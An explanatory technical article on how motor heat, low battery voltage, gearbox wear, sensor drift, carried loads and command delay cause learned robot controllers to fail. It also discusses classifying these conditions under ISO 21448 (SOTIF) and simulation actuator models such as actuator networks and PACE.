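# Hardware conditions inside a robot that make learned controllers fail

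## What a learned robot controller takes for granted about its hardware

A learned robot controller, which roboticists call a policy, is a neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into movement commands. They train it in a physics simulator or on recordings of a robot at work, then install it on a robot whose physical condition keeps changing. Motors heat up, battery voltage drops, gearboxes wear, sensors drift out of calibration, the robot picks up loads, and commands arrive late. We can call these six conditions together the robot's hardware state at a given moment. A robot can fall over because of one of them even when all its components work.

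A policy controls very little of the robot's body directly. In most systems it outputs positions, and a chain of other components has to turn those positions into force.

### From a sensor reading to a moving leg

A walking robot's policy typically runs fifty times a second. Each time, it receives joint angles from encoders and the tilt and rotation of the trunk from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), and it outputs one number per joint. Software scales each number and adds it to the joint's angle in a reference posture to get a target angle q\*. In *Fiatlux* (2026), a simulated benchmark in which a humanoid climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, the policy sets targets for 53 joints this way.

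A faster loop, the joint controller, then compares the target with the joint's measured angle q and speed q̇ and computes a torque:

τ = kp(q\* − q) − kd·q̇

This is the proportional-derivative, or PD, law. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, with stiffness kp. The second resists motion, with damping kd. The general form also has a target speed, but *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) sets it to zero, as most walking policies do, so the second term only damps. With kp at 100 newton-metres per radian, a joint that is 0.1 radian (about 6°) short of its target gets 10 newton-metres of torque from the first term. The law does not use past error, so a joint that holds up a weight never quite reaches its target. If holding the weight takes 10 newton-metres, the joint stays 0.1 radian below the target.

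Next, a motor driver turns the torque into electric current. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, give the standard motor equations. Torque is proportional to current, τm = kt·i, and current obeys

L·di/dt = v − R·i − ke·ωm

where v is the applied voltage, L the winding's inductance, R its resistance, and ke·ωm the counter-voltage that a motor generates by spinning at speed ωm. Once the current settles, it equals (v − ke·ωm)/R. The most torque a motor can give therefore falls as it spins faster, and falls again when there is less voltage to apply. The gearbox multiplies the torque, loses some of it to friction and passes the rest to the link, the rigid segment (a shin, a forearm) that moves. The encoders read the new angle and the loop starts over.

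Robot arms increasingly run a different sort of policy, the vision-language-action model (VLA). *VLALagBench* (2026) describes a VLA as a vision-language model that encodes the camera images and a written instruction, plus a second module, the action expert, that predicts a sequence of future actions at once, called an action chunk. Chunks exist because these models are slow. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, put one pass through the network at 50 to 300 milliseconds and the length of a chunk at half a second to two seconds. In *Language-Forcing* (2026), a humanoid system, a chunk has 48 steps, of which the robot executes 20 at 50 Hz before it requests another, so it follows each plan for 0.4 seconds. If something bumps the arm during that time, only the joint controller responds, and it pushes the arm back towards the old targets even if they are no longer appropriate.

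The six conditions enter this path at different points:

- Sensor drift comes in at the start, and often twice, since the policy and the joint controller both use the encoder. If an encoder reads 2° too high, the controller drives the joint until the reading matches the target, and the real joint ends up 2° too low.
- Delay comes in between the reading and the torque. The command fits a posture that the robot has already left.
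- Battery voltage caps v in the motor equation.
- Heat acts on the motor too, because the resistance of the windings rises with temperature. It can also end the run outright: the Unitree Go2, a robot dog, shuts down when any one motor reaches about 86 °C, according to Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*.
- Wear acts in the gearbox, as changed friction and as backlash, the free play that lets a motor turn a little before the link follows.
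- A carried load acts on the link. The same torque accelerates it less, and the joint hangs further below its target.

Low voltage and warm windings are easy to miss because the driver compensates for both. As long as it has spare voltage, it raises the applied voltage v until the current is right, and the leg moves as it did in training. The motor falls short only when a movement requires high torque at high speed, which tends to happen when a walking robot stumbles.

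The PD law is the same in all six cases and produces the same torque for a hot motor as for a cold one. Many systems clip that torque before execution, as *HumanoidNDM* (2026) does at the hardware limits, but the limit is normally one rated value per joint that doesn't change as the motor warms up.

### What training builds in

Some assumptions about the body are explicit in the constants around the network. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) scales each policy output by 0.25·τmax/kp, where τmax is the joint's maximum allowable torque and kp is its stiffness gain. The kp cancels in the PD law, so at rest in the default posture, an output of 1 commands a quarter of the maximum torque. If heat or low voltage has halved the torque the motor can deliver, the same output uses half of what is left. *HumanX* (2026) derives the stiffness from the rotor's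 inertia and the square of the gear ratio, so the gains account for the design of the motor and gearbox but not for the weight of whatever the robot carries.

The controller's remaining assumptions about its hardware are in the network's weights, where nobody can read them directly. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because the policy is trained only on the combined effect of its commands and the joint controller's response, so one cannot treat the two independently. The policy's joint targets are often whatever numbers produced a useful torque on the training body, rather than positions the joint is meant to reach.

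Walking policies train on a simulated body. They learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, and Bao and colleagues estimate that a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions. On a real biped, that would take months, involve many falls and wear out the robot. But simulators often treat actuators (motor, gearbox, drive electronics and low-level controller together) as perfect torque sources. A policy trained this way can learn aggressive, finely timed corrections that depend on torque arriving at once and in full. The resulting difference in behaviour between the simulation and the physical robot is called the sim-to-real gap, and better actuator models are one way to narrow it. The joint controller may also differ. In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it runs at 200 Hz in the simulator and at 8 kHz on the robot.

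The usual remedy is domain randomisation. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new values for physical parameters such as link mass, joint friction, motor strength and delay. If the ranges are wide enough to include the real robot's values, the policy should cope with it. Designers have to judge how wide to make the ranges. Bao and colleagues warn that narrow ranges miss the real robot, while very wide ones produce overly cautious or unstable policies. Designers also choose which parameters to vary. Ségas and colleagues varied the load on their robot dog's back between 0 and 5 kg and moved its centre of mass by up to 5 cm either way, but did not vary the PD gains. A policy trained this way gets plenty of practice with loads around 3 kg but none with a 12 kg load.

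Slow changes are harder for randomisation to handle. Episodes last seconds, and a value drawn at the start normally stays fixed until the end. Ségas and colleagues calculate that 10 extra watts of heating in a motor raise its temperature by about half a degree over 20 seconds, but would eventually raise it by roughly 20 degrees. Randomisation can therefore expose a policy to many weak motors, but not to a motor that gets weaker because of how the policy walks.

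A policy can work out a good deal about its body without a dedicated sensor. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* that designers almost always feed in a short history of recent readings, and that policies with memory do better under randomised dynamics. *Fiatlux* also returns the previous command to the policy, because it carries information about the actuator that the joint sensors don't expose. A knee that keeps falling short of its targets shows up in that history, and a trained network can respond to it. This is probably why learned walking tolerates as much hardware variation as it does. However, Bao and colleagues consider such policies robust only within the range of conditions met in training, and they name actuator heating, payload changes and wear among the gradual drifts that carry a robot out of that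 range. A standard policy outputs only joint targets, so it can't report that it has reached the limit of that range.

Training from demonstrations avoids the simulator. A person steers the robot through a task, or an existing controller performs it, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded commands from the recorded sensor readings. The network's assumptions therefore come from a real robot as it was on the days of the recording. Suppose an arm lifts a kettle, and holding it takes 5 newton-metres at one joint with the stiffness, kp, set to 100. The recorded target must then be 0.05 radian, about 3°, above the angle where the arm actually hangs. The network learns to reproduce this offset, but nothing in the data marks it as compensation for a weight. If the stiffness is later halved, the arm hangs a further 3° lower on the same commands. A kettle twice as heavy has much the same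 effect.

Zhang and Deng make the general point that a position target is correct only under the gains it was trained with, and that the policy neither observes the conversion into torque nor represents it in its output. Pooling data from many robots helps somewhat. The large collections they describe hold over a million trajectories from dozens of robots, but this variety across machines includes little about how one machine behaves when it is hot and its battery is low. Small errors also matter more here, because a cloned policy that strays from the recorded states has no example of how to get back, and its errors compound, as Ha and colleagues note.

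### From a hot motor to an injured person

Car makers met the same kind of problem earlier, when driver-assistance systems caused dangerous situations even though every part worked as designed. Their answer is ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), an international standard on the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It complements an older standard, ISO 26262, which deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems.

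In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that activates a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability. The system then reacts in a way that contributes to hazardous behaviour, which can lead to harm, depending on the surroundings. An example in the standard is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on the motorway.

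Suppose a humanoid is carrying a parcel downstairs late in its shift, with a warm knee motor and a low battery, and lands badly on one step. The policy outputs a corrective target, which the PD law converts into a torque of, say, 80 newton-metres, but the motor can supply only 50. The knee folds and the robot falls towards a person on the stairs below.

The triggering condition is the reduced knee torque at the moment of the stumble. The functional insufficiency is that the policy commands corrections without regard to the available torque. One could equally place the insufficiency in the motor, since ISO gives "limited actuation" as an example of a performance insufficiency. The fall is the hazardous behaviour and the injury is the harm. The person's position on the stairs contributes to the harm but is not its source, a distinction the standard draws explicitly. Keeping people off the stairs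 and keeping the motor cool are therefore separate measures, and either could prevent the injury.

All of this is borrowed from ISO 21448, which applies to road vehicles. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, read the standard as concerned mainly with crashes that stem from sensor limitations, deficient driving behaviour and incomplete specifications. Its text also leaves room for the state of the machine. A scene can include aspects of the vehicle such as tyre pressure, and several conditions can build up gradually before the hazardous behaviour occurs, which also describes a motor heating while a battery drains. Engineers still disagree about where such conditions end and faults begin. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) allows that miscalibration through ageing may belong under either ISO 21448 or the standard for faults.

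### How fast each condition arrives, and what the robot can measure

Whether a robot can respond to its hardware state depends on how quickly that state changes and whether the robot measures it. Commercial robots report more of this state than one might expect. According to Unitree, every motor on its G1 humanoid reports surface temperature, winding temperature, terminal voltage and estimated torque. Rainbow Robotics lists joint temperatures and currents, battery state and force-torque sensors for its RB-Y1. Boston Dynamics' *Joint Control API (Beta)* streams joint position, velocity and load at 333 Hz and returns a tag from the last command so that users can time the control loop.

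| Condition | Timescale | Signal available to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Command delay | Milliseconds to tenths of a second | Timestamps, or an echoed command tag (Boston Dynamics) |
| Battery voltage | Seconds under heavy load; hours as the charge runs down | Motor terminal voltage (Unitree); battery state |
| Carried load | At once, when the robot picks something up | Force-torque sensors where fitted (Rainbow Robotics); otherwise only indirect estimates |
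| Motor heat | Minutes to tens of minutes | Surface and winding temperature (Unitree) |
| Sensor drift | Minutes for an IMU that is warming up; weeks or months for a joint's zero point | Usually none; comparison with another sensor or a recalibration |
| Joint wear | Months | No direct signal; rising friction or position error |

The entries for drift and wear are orders of magnitude and no more. Both vary a great deal with the robot and its work.

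Load and wear can be hard to tell apart because both can affect the same torque estimate. Muraccioli and colleagues run an observer, a program that compares a robot's actual motion with the motion it should have made and attributes the difference to an outside torque. The observer needs no force sensor, which is why they could use it on the Unitree H1 humanoid. But its estimate combines contact forces, torque tracking errors and errors in the robot model. A heavy box and a stiff gearbox can both raise the estimate, and an operator can't tell from the estimate alone which one the robot has.

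A robot may also measure something that its policy never receives. Boston Dynamics leaves battery charge and fault information out of its fast stream, so programs have to query a separate service for them at a lower rate. Ségas and colleagues sampled all twelve motor temperatures of their robot dog at 50 Hz, but their baseline policy had no temperature input and no thermal term in its reward. With 5 kg on its back, the robot walked for 19 minutes before shutting down from heat.

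## Telling a triggering condition from a fault or an operating limit

When a robot's knee buckles on a staircase, the fall looks the same whether the motor was hot, had burned out or was carrying twice its rated load. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), the forerunner of ISO 21448, similarly notes that a broken system and a sound one can have identical effects at the vehicle level. An analyst therefore has to classify the state of the hardware rather than the fall.

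If a part has failed, the hazard falls under functional safety, which ISO 26262 covers for cars, and engineers respond with diagnostics, backup parts and a safe stop. If nothing has failed but the policy handles the state badly, the hazard falls under SOTIF, and engineers retrain the policy or restrict what it may do. If the robot should never have been in that state, it has passed an operating limit, and engineers need to keep it out of that state. The classification also affects how engineers analyze the hazard. They give each hazard under ISO 26262 an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, but they don't give one to SOTIF hazards. Koopman and Widen explain that the level is based on severity, exposure and controllability, and determines how much mitigation the hazard needs.

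### Where ISO draws the line

ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults, such as a cracked solder joint, and systematic faults, such as a software bug that every unit shares. According to the introduction to ISO 21448, functional insufficiencies could also be considered systematic faults, but the two standards start from different assumptions. ISO 26262 assumes the intended functionality is safe and addresses deviations from it, while a SOTIF analysis examines whether the intended functionality is itself safe. A motor that gives less torque when warm, as its datasheet predicts, is not deviating from its intended functionality.

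Of the two editions, the 2019 text is more explicit about hardware. Its categories of possible triggers for sensors and actuators include the surroundings, such as weather, glare and interference from other vehicles, as well as accuracy, response time, durability and, for actuators, "authority capability", roughly how much an actuator can do. The last four correspond closely to a robot's problems with sensor drift, delay, wear, and the loss of torque from heat or low voltage. In ISO's example of delay, several cars with no faults follow one another on adaptive cruise control. Slow control loops can make each car brake harder than the one in front, until one can't brake hard enough and its driver has to step in.

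The tests suggested in the 2019 text also include accelerated life testing to expose the ageing of sensors and actuators, and actuator tests in which the load changes from medium to maximum. The same text leaves faults to ISO 26262, so ISO evidently saw no contradiction in treating an ageing actuator as a SOTIF matter. However, the categories and tests were guidance, and only the text's stated objectives were binding.

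ISO revised the definitions in the 2022 edition and replaced "triggering event" with "triggering condition". Clause 7.3.3 is titled "Potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions related to sensors and actuators". The edition's recommended methods, reproduced in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024), include an analysis of the actuators' design and potential limitations. Actuators therefore clearly belong in a SOTIF analysis, but people disagree about whether the analysis should cover an actuator's present condition as well as the limits of its design.

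### The case for looking only outside the machine

Many analysts look for triggering conditions in the system's surroundings. Fu, Seemann and colleagues call them "external factors" in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), and give weather, glare and unusual road users as examples. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case* (2023) builds its list from taxonomies of vehicle operating conditions, at the scenario level rather than the system level. Conrad and Schildbach analysed software that plans a car's path six seconds ahead, but left out actuator failures, controller failures and performance degradation because they considered these part of functional safety.

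There are decent reasons to focus on triggering conditions outside the machine. ISO defines a triggering condition as a condition of a scenario, and most people picture a scenario as roads, weather and traffic. A list of external conditions is also reusable. Fog can be on the list for every car, whereas a list of warm motors and worn gearboxes has to be redone for every design. Causes inside the machine are also hard to study from outside. Fu and colleagues worked from public reports and road-test videos, and they classified the system's wrong outputs partly because tracing root causes takes detailed knowledge of its hardware and software. Finally, functional-safety engineers are used to dealing with deteriorating hardware, and it is simpler to make one group responsible for a problem than two.

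Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) tried to identify triggering conditions more exactly in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which represents a machine as a loop of controllers, actuators, sensors and the process they control. The analyst works out how each command in the loop could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. The team studied one hazard, a driverless car coming too close to a pedestrian, and derived 103 ways it could arise. They removed those caused by faults, mainly errors and failures in control units and communication networks, and linked the remaining 55 to 18 triggering conditions, such as a low sun that dazzles the sensors.

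Graubohm and colleagues place triggering conditions in the process block, which they label "vehicle in its environment". The resulting insufficiency can occur anywhere in the loop. In the low-sun example, the condition is in the surroundings and the insufficiency is in perception. They make one exception, for foreseeable misuse, because a person can also interfere elsewhere, for instance by giving direct control commands.

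This placement suits some robot conditions better than others. The process block contains the vehicle as well as the road, and one of the team's triggering conditions is a dirty vehicle, even though they set out to concentrate on external events. A box in a robot's arms fits there just as well. Motor temperature is harder to place because actuators have their own block. An analyst who keeps to the scheme can put the cause, such as twenty minutes of walking with a heavy load on a warm day, in the process block and treat the hot winding as a link between that cause and the fall. This is a bit contrived, but a test engineer can reproduce a load and a walking time more easily than an isolated winding temperature.

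### The case for including the machine's own state

Under the external reading, a warm motor can end up being no team's responsibility. Conrad and Schildbach leave degradation to functional safety. But Koopman and Widen read ISO 26262 as implicitly assuming that a system is safe if it perfectly implements its design intent, and a motor at 75 °C may be working as designed. The functional-safety team would then find no fault, the SOTIF team would not have looked at the motor, and nobody would check whether the policy can recover from a stumble when the knee motor is warm.

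Hazards without faults aren't rare, at least in cars. Fu and colleagues reviewed more than 2,500 disengagements, in which a vehicle stopped driving itself or a person took over, from California's reports for 2021. Functional insufficiencies caused them five times as often as faults did. The companies' descriptions are often vague, and the ratio may be quite different for robots, but it's a good reason to keep looking for a cause when no fault is found.

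The argument for including internal states starts from the part's specification. A motor that is below its maximum rated temperature and delivers the torque its datasheet gives for its current temperature has not failed. If the robot falls because its policy commanded torque that only a cold motor could deliver, the shortcoming is in the policy. Fu and colleagues give a very similar example of an insufficiency in cars, a planner that produces a path the vehicle's actuators can't follow.

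ISO's definitions allow this reading. The operational design domain, ISO's term for the conditions in which a system is designed to function, may include "intrinsic" conditions, such as the vehicle's own speed, computing capability and sensing capability. The standard also describes a sensor blocked by ice as something that can lead to hazardous behaviour. ISO's remark that a scene can include tyre pressure is weaker support, because the same remark also includes failed parts, which ISO 26262 covers. Being part of the scene is therefore not enough to make a hardware state a triggering condition, and another criterion is needed to distinguish the warm motor from the failed one.

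Even Conrad and Schildbach's list is broader than you would expect from what they exclude. It includes a very lopsided load and a high centre of gravity, either of which can break the planner's assumption that the car hardly rolls. It also includes extreme combinations of tyre stiffness, such as front tyres at 200 kilonewtons per radian with rear tyres at 60, which might lead the planner to choose a path that the car can't drive. All of these are physical properties of the car that lie within the limits Conrad and Schildbach set beforehand, which are loads that the vehicle type permits and tyres within a specified range. In effect, they exclude hardware that performs worse than it should and include hardware that is within its limits but hard to handle.

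For robots, whether the hardware meets its specification is a better boundary than whether the condition arises inside or outside the robot. But this test depends heavily on how the maker writes the specification. If it is too loose, conditions that should count as faults are classed as triggering conditions. Without a specification, the analyst has nothing to check the hardware against.

### A test for hardware states

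The distinction can be turned into three questions, to be asked in this order:

1. **Is the part within its own specification?** If not, the state is a fault and goes to functional safety.
2. **Is the state within the robot's declared use?** Declared use means the loads, temperatures, battery levels and running times that the maker permits. If the state is outside them, the robot has passed an operating limit, and the analyst has to find out how it got there.
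3. **Would an adequate policy cope, with the same hardware and the same sensors?** Coping includes slowing down or stopping safely. If the answer is yes, the installed policy has a functional insufficiency. If it is no, the maker has permitted a use that the hardware can't support, and has to improve the hardware or narrow the permitted use. Either way the state belongs to SOTIF.

Nobody has an adequate policy to compare with, so the last question has to be answered indirectly. One option is to run several controllers through the same situation. Fu and colleagues did this in simulation with three driving systems, and their results suggest that even an advanced system has weaknesses that one could compensate for by switching at the right moment to another system, possibly a less advanced one. If any controller gets through on the same hardware, the situation was survivable and the others fell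 short. If they all fail, the result is less informative, since they may share a weakness, but a calculation can help. In the staircase example, it would show that the knee motor couldn't supply the torque for the recovery step. No policy could have made that step, though a better one might have walked more slowly and not needed it.

A state that passes the first two questions is still only what ISO calls a *potential* triggering condition until someone establishes that it can start a hazardous reaction. For example, a motor at 75 °C probably can't start one while the robot is standing still.

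The table applies the test to five cases, assuming that the motor shuts down at about 86 °C, as on the Unitree Go2, and that its maker permits operation up to that temperature.

| Hardware state | Part within specification? | Within declared use? | Would an adequate policy cope? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor at 75 °C | Yes | Yes | Yes, by moving so that it needs less torque, or by resting | Potential triggering condition (SOTIF) |
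| Motor at its shutdown temperature | Yes, the cut-out works as designed | No | Not once the torque has gone, but it could have slowed down earlier | Operating limit; the way the robot reached it is a SOTIF matter |
| Worn gearbox within tolerance | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it tolerates the extra play and friction | Potential triggering condition (SOTIF) |
| Dead encoder | No | Not needed | Not needed | Fault (functional safety) |
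| Load above the rating | Yes, at least at first | No | Perhaps, by refusing the load or putting it down | Operating limit; also a potential triggering condition if the misuse is foreseeable |

The shutdown case is the most likely to be misclassified, because a robot whose legs go limp looks broken. ISO's 2019 text treats a designed cap on how hard an emergency braking system may brake as part of the intended behaviour, and only a failure of the cap belongs to ISO 26262. Similarly, a thermal cut-out that trips at 86 °C as designed is not a fault, but it is a fault if the cut-out fails to trip and the winding burns.

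Calling the shutdown temperature an operating limit doesn't settle who must keep the robot within it. Pilots are supposed to keep their aircraft out of weather it can't handle, but an autonomous robot has no pilot. Koopman and Widen argue that an autonomous system must by default enforce its own limits. It may have to refuse to start a job, and it also needs an acceptably safe response when something forces it out of its permitted conditions at short notice. A robot that heats up to 86 °C by walking on a staircase has crossed its limit without anyone misusing it, and its lack of such a response is a functional insufficiency.

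An excessive load usually involves a person. If a worker hands a 7 kg box to an arm rated for 5 kg, this would count as direct misuse under ISO 21448, meaning use that the maker didn't intend and that could itself cause the hazardous behaviour. Reasonably foreseeable direct misuse is a potential triggering condition, even when the user manual forbids it. The 2019 text describes a driver who starts automated parking with a large item sticking out of the open boot, and suggests allowing automated parking only when the boot is closed. The robot's equivalent would be to weigh the box before lifting it. Deliberate abuse, such as disabling the load check to lift 7 kg boxes all day, falls outside ISO 21448.

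The specified boundary between a triggering condition and a fault can be arbitrary. If a gearbox maker tolerates 0.5° of backlash, a knee with 0.49° is a SOTIF matter and a knee with 0.51° has a fault, although the policy will behave almost identically on both. The engineers responsible for SOTIF and those responsible for faults should therefore both test slightly past the boundary. A dead encoder is clearly a fault, but whether an encoder that reads 2° too high is a fault or a triggering condition depends on the maker's stated accuracy for the assembled joint, which many makers don't provide.

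An analyst also needs to test combinations of states. The warm knee and the low battery on the staircase might each pass the test alone but still be too much together, and testing one state at a time will miss this.

### Which standards reach a robot

ISO 21448 applies only to series-production road vehicles, excluding mopeds. A second edition reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, with the same limits in its stated scope.

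The closest equivalent outside road traffic is ISO/CD 6135, *Earth moving machinery*, a committee draft of a SOTIF standard for diggers and similar machines. It follows the car standard closely and leaves faults to a separate series, ISO 19014. Two of its provisions would matter to robot makers if they borrowed from it. It will apply to existing systems adapted to new operating conditions, which is a common way to deploy a robot. It also excludes machines that keep learning after development, so a policy that updates its own weights in the field would be out of scope.

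The classification matters less under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles. It requires developers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. According to Koopman and Widen, UL 4600 is concerned with overall risk and strongly recommends adding up the risks from different sources. The risk of a fall caused by a warm motor would count towards that total whether or not anyone called the motor faulty. This approach is attractive for robots, where the boundary is often blurred, but UL 4600 is also a vehicle standard, as is ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

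Robot makers do have a machinery standard for faults. *Safety of machinery* (2023), part 1 of ISO 13849, sets out how to design the parts of a control system that perform safety functions, including their software, whether the machine runs on electric, hydraulic or pneumatic power. A maker can use it to show that a protective stop will still work when a circuit fails, but not to decide whether a learned policy can keep a robot walking safely when its knee joint is warm.

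## Modelling the actuators: what simulation-trained walking taught

An engineer can test in simulation whether a policy still walks on a warm knee only if the simulated knee produces torque the way the real one does. Some simulators treated actuators as perfect torque sources, and policies that walked well in them fell over on real robots. The researchers who set out to fix this mostly wanted a policy that worked on a robot in good condition, but the quantities they learned to measure, such as friction and delay, are largely the ones that heat, wear and the other hardware conditions change.

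### Why ideal motors failed

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained walking policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, with twelve motorised joints. They used the same training procedure with different models of the robot's actuators. One model was ideal, with no delay and any torque on demand. The policy trained on it couldn't take a single step on the real robot without falling. The limbs shook violently, probably because the simulation had not accounted properly for the delays between a command and the resulting torque.

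On recordings of the robot walking, the ideal actuator model's torques differed from the measured ones by 5.74 newton-metres on average, for joints that produce 40 at most. Delay makes such errors worse, because a late correction can push a leg that is already returning, and the policy then has to compensate for that push.

Some of the difficulty comes from the gearbox. An electric motor traditionally needed a high gear ratio to produce enough torque for a leg, and Ha and colleagues explain that such a gearbox has so much friction that pushing on the joint doesn't turn the motor. The motor current is then a poor guide to the torque at the joint, so designers put a torque sensor or a spring after the gearbox. ANYmal uses springs, in what are called series-elastic actuators. The springs protect the gears from impacts and allow accurate torque measurement, but they also slow the joint's response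 by an amount that depends on the size of the movement. Most newer walking robots use strong motors with low gear ratios, for which current is a much better guide to torque.

### Two early answers: equations and a neural network

*Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) combined an analytic model of the motor and its latency with domain randomisation, and its policies transferred to Minitaur, a small four-legged robot whose motors drive the legs directly. Because there is no gearbox or spring between motor and leg, the standard motor equations account for most of the torque at the joint. Hwangbo and colleagues admired the result but argued that the method depends on an accurate analytic model, which one can write for a direct-drive motor but not for servomotors, hydraulic cylinders or their own robot's spring-loaded joints.

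The team tried an analytic model that ran the actuator's real controller code inside the simulator, with physical parameters from experiments and design drawings. An earlier model of this type of actuator had nearly a hundred parameters. The team adjusted latency, damping and friction by hand for more than a week, but the resulting policy still fell before completing a step.

So they trained a small neural network, called an actuator network, to predict the torque instead. For each joint, it takes the position error (the target angle minus the measured one) and the velocity, each taken now, 0.01 seconds ago and 0.02 seconds ago. It computes one torque from these six numbers. The network has three hidden layers of 32 units, or about 2,400 weights.

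The actuator model needs a history of the joint's motion because much of what determines the torque can't be measured directly, including the motor's own speed behind the spring and the internal state of the drive electronics. Both affect how the joint has just moved, so the history has to span more time than all the communication delays and the mechanical response combined.

To collect training data, the team had the robot move its feet in sine waves of 5 to 10 cm at frequencies from 1 to 25 Hz, so that they touched and left the ground, while someone disturbed the robot by hand. Recording its twelve identical actuators at 400 Hz gave more than a million samples in under four minutes. With a narrower range of frequencies, the simulated joints oscillated unnaturally during policy training.

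On held-out data, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, against 3.55 for the ideal model. On recordings of the learned walking policies, the errors were 0.97 and 5.74. The policies trained with the network walked, got up after falls and ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% above ANYmal's previous record. The running policy had reached 1.58 metres per second in simulation, so it was only slightly slower on the robot.

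The network assumes that each joint can be modelled separately, and Hwangbo and colleagues warn that this may not hold for hydraulic actuators that share one pressure reservoir. Electric joints share a battery, so when one leg pushes hard, the voltage can drop for all the others. A network that receives only one joint's motion can't represent that effect.

### Fitting a few physical parameters

Six years later, the same laboratory at ETH Zurich went back to physical equations. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, present a method called PACE, which describes each joint by this equation:

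Iₐ·q̈ + d·q̇ = sat[kp(q\* − q + b) − kd·q̇ + τcomp] + τf

The expression in square brackets is the PD law plus a joint offset b and τcomp, which covers any corrections the motor's firmware adds. The function "sat" caps the torque at the actuator's limit. On the left, Iₐ is the joint's effective inertia, including the spinning rotor, and d is viscous damping, which grows with speed. The last term, τf, is dry friction, which opposes motion with a constant torque. PACE fits Iₐ, d, τf and b for every joint, plus one delay for the whole robot, for a total of 49 parameters on a robot with twelve joints.

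The procedure goes as follows:

1. Engineers hang the robot up so that its legs swing freely, and command all joints to oscillate at a gradually rising frequency for 20 to 60 seconds. They record only the commands and the encoder readings.
2. A simulator runs 4,096 copies of the robot, each with a different guess at the 49 numbers, and replays the same commands.
3. A search algorithm scores each copy by the mean squared difference between simulated and measured joint angles, then draws new guesses near the best ones. This takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.
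4. The team trains a policy in the fitted simulator, with varied terrain, pushes and ground friction but no randomisation of the robot's own dynamics.

Bjelonic and colleagues don't fit the gains kp and kd. If friction is ignored, doubling the inertia, the damping and both gains together doesn't change how the joint moves. A recording of joint angles therefore doesn't show whether the joint is heavy with stiff control or light with soft control, so the gains must be known in advance.

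A comparison on ANYmal tested three policies: one trained with no actuator model, one with an actuator network and one with PACE. The network was the manufacturer's current one, which has a memory and was probably trained on more data than the 2019 version. With no actuator model, the robot failed within about three seconds of walking forward but could still turn on the spot, so a test limited to turning would have missed the problem. The other two policies performed about equally, averaging 0.85 metres per second when commanded to walk at 1 metre per second.

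With the legs in the air, PACE reproduced the joint's motion more closely than the network, which was off by a steady 5° or so at one hip joint. That test somewhat favours PACE, because the method is fitted to legs swinging in the air. The more useful result is that, on the ground, PACE did as well with 20 seconds of encoder data as the network, which needs torque measurements.

It's a little puzzling that 49 parameters were enough when a far more detailed analytic model had failed in 2019. The newer ANYmal's different, stronger actuators may partly explain this. The fitting also changed. Hwangbo and colleagues tuned parts of their model by hand to match torques, while PACE automatically searches for values that make the whole robot move correctly. The 2019 model may therefore have failed more because of its parameter values than its equations.

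Those numbers may not match the physical part they are named after. On Tytan, another of the team's robots, the fitted inertia of one hip joint was about four times what the rotor and firmware would account for. A separate measurement showed that the thigh's inertia was more than three times the value in the design drawings, and the fit had attributed most of the missing inertia to the joint. This is fine for training a policy, but an engineer can't treat a fitted value as a direct measurement of the motor.

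Bjelonic and colleagues also report that ANYmal used 32% less energy for a given weight and distance than with an earlier policy trained on an actuator network. That figure deserves some caution because the earlier runs used a previous model of the robot, in air at 26 °C rather than 10 °C.

### Gradients, and comparisons without a starting point

PACE has to try thousands of guesses because an ordinary simulator doesn't show which way to change a parameter. A differentiable simulator, by contrast, computes how much each predicted angle would change if, say, friction were slightly higher, so an optimiser can adjust all the parameters at once in the direction that reduces the error. In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) used this method on a motor with a 210:1 gearbox. They cut the recordings into short segments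 and restarted the simulation from the measured state at the start of each, which kept small errors from building up.

They compared models by their average position error over a ten-second test. A network trained on torque measurements from a test stand had an error of 14.2 milliradians (0.8°). Those measurements came mostly from steady rotation, and the network did badly when the motor sped up or slowed down. A model with three parameters, fitted to recorded motion, reduced the error to 8.7 milliradians. A network with about 1,200 weights reduced it to 7.5, a small improvement for so many more parameters. Gradients help when there are many parameters to fit, but for the three-parameter model, a search without them found an equally good answer in the same time.

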